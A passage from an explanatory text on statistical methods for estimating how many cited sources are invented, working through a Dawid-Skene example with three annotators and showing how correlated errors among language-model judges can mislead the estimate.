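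Another option is to check a random sample of the real items thoroughly. Suppose annotators mark 10% of all citations as invented. In the sample they mark 11%, but a thorough search shows that only 7% are invented. The labels were four points too high in the sample, so the simplest version subtracts four points from 10% and reports 6%. PPI++, a refinement, adjusts the size of the correction to reduce the margin of error. Nobody has to imitate a model's inventions, but the thorough search has to settle every case in the sample, and a small sample may contain hardly any inventions.

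### The Dawid-Skene model

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate annotators' accuracy from their labels alone, without known answers. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes it, their model assumes that each annotator has fixed error rates and that annotators' errors are independent given the true label. If one annotator misses an invented source, for example, the others are no more likely to miss it.

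Suppose that annotators A, B and C label 100 citations, with the results in the first two columns below. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with a guess. Here, 20% of the citations are invented, and every annotator has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90.
2. Use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each citation is to be invented. For one that A and B marked and C didn't, the figure for "invented" is 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.0256, and for "genuine" it is 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.0072. The probability is 0.0256 ÷ (0.0256 + 0.0072), or 0.78.
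3. Add up the probabilities to update the guess. They come to 15.7 invented citations. The ones that A marked account for 14.6 of these, so A's sensitivity rises to 0.93, and so does B's. C's falls to 0.69. Specificity is updated in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new figures until they stop changing.

| Who marked the citation as invented | Citations | Probability that it is invented, first round | Second round |
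|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 10 | 0.99 | Over 0.99 |
| A and B only | 6 | 0.78 | Over 0.99 |
| C only | 10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Nobody | 74 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

The calculation gives 16 invented citations, the ones that both A and B marked. By this estimate, A and B made no errors, while C missed six invented citations and wrongly marked ten others. This would be a sensible conclusion if the three made their errors independently, because A and B would then be very unlikely to agree on every citation by chance.

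But A and B might be language models that search the same index, while C searches the publishers' websites. The six citations that only A and B marked could be real district reports that the index lacks, and the ten that only C marked could be inventions that were added to the index. In that case C is right about every citation, 20 are invented, and the Dawid-Skene model has mislabelled 16 of the 100. The labels are identical under both explanations, so no calculation that uses only these labels can determine which is correct.

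Even with correct error rates, combining annotators' votes can give the wrong label if some of the votes are related. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with three language models, two of which share training data and prompt templates. A calculation that assumes independence chooses the wrong label, even with the true error rates of all three, because it counts the two related votes as separate evidence. The paper's alternative includes terms for how strongly each pair of annotators tends to agree.

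Language models do share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models acted as judges and labeled 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Under a standard formula, the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. *JABER* (2026) lists shared model families, training data, prompts and evaluation criteria among the things that make judges' errors more alike.

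Difficult items can also make errors coincide, even among annotators who have nothing in common. For example, no annotator will find a genuine report that isn't online. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares Dawid-Skene with GLAD, a model that gives each item its own difficulty. But GLAD assumes that annotators miss inventions as often as they raise false alarms, which is unlikely when they are told to answer "no" if in doubt.

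The number of annotators also matters. With yes-or-no labels, two annotators produce four combinations of votes, which give three independent figures. The Dawid-Skene model must estimate five unknowns: the true rate, and a sensitivity and a specificity for each annotator. Many different estimates therefore fit the votes equally well. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method with only two language models as annotators, but took its starting values from 400 items that people had labelled. Three annotators give seven independent figures for seven unknowns, which is just enough for an estimate but leaves none to test whether the annotators' errors are independent.

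Researchers who use the model should therefore include planted items and compare the annotators' real accuracy on them with the model's estimates. In the example, planted district reports would show that A and B raise false alarms. To show that A and B also miss inventions, researchers would have to plant invented references that other papers have already copied, because the index couldn't yet contain newly invented ones.
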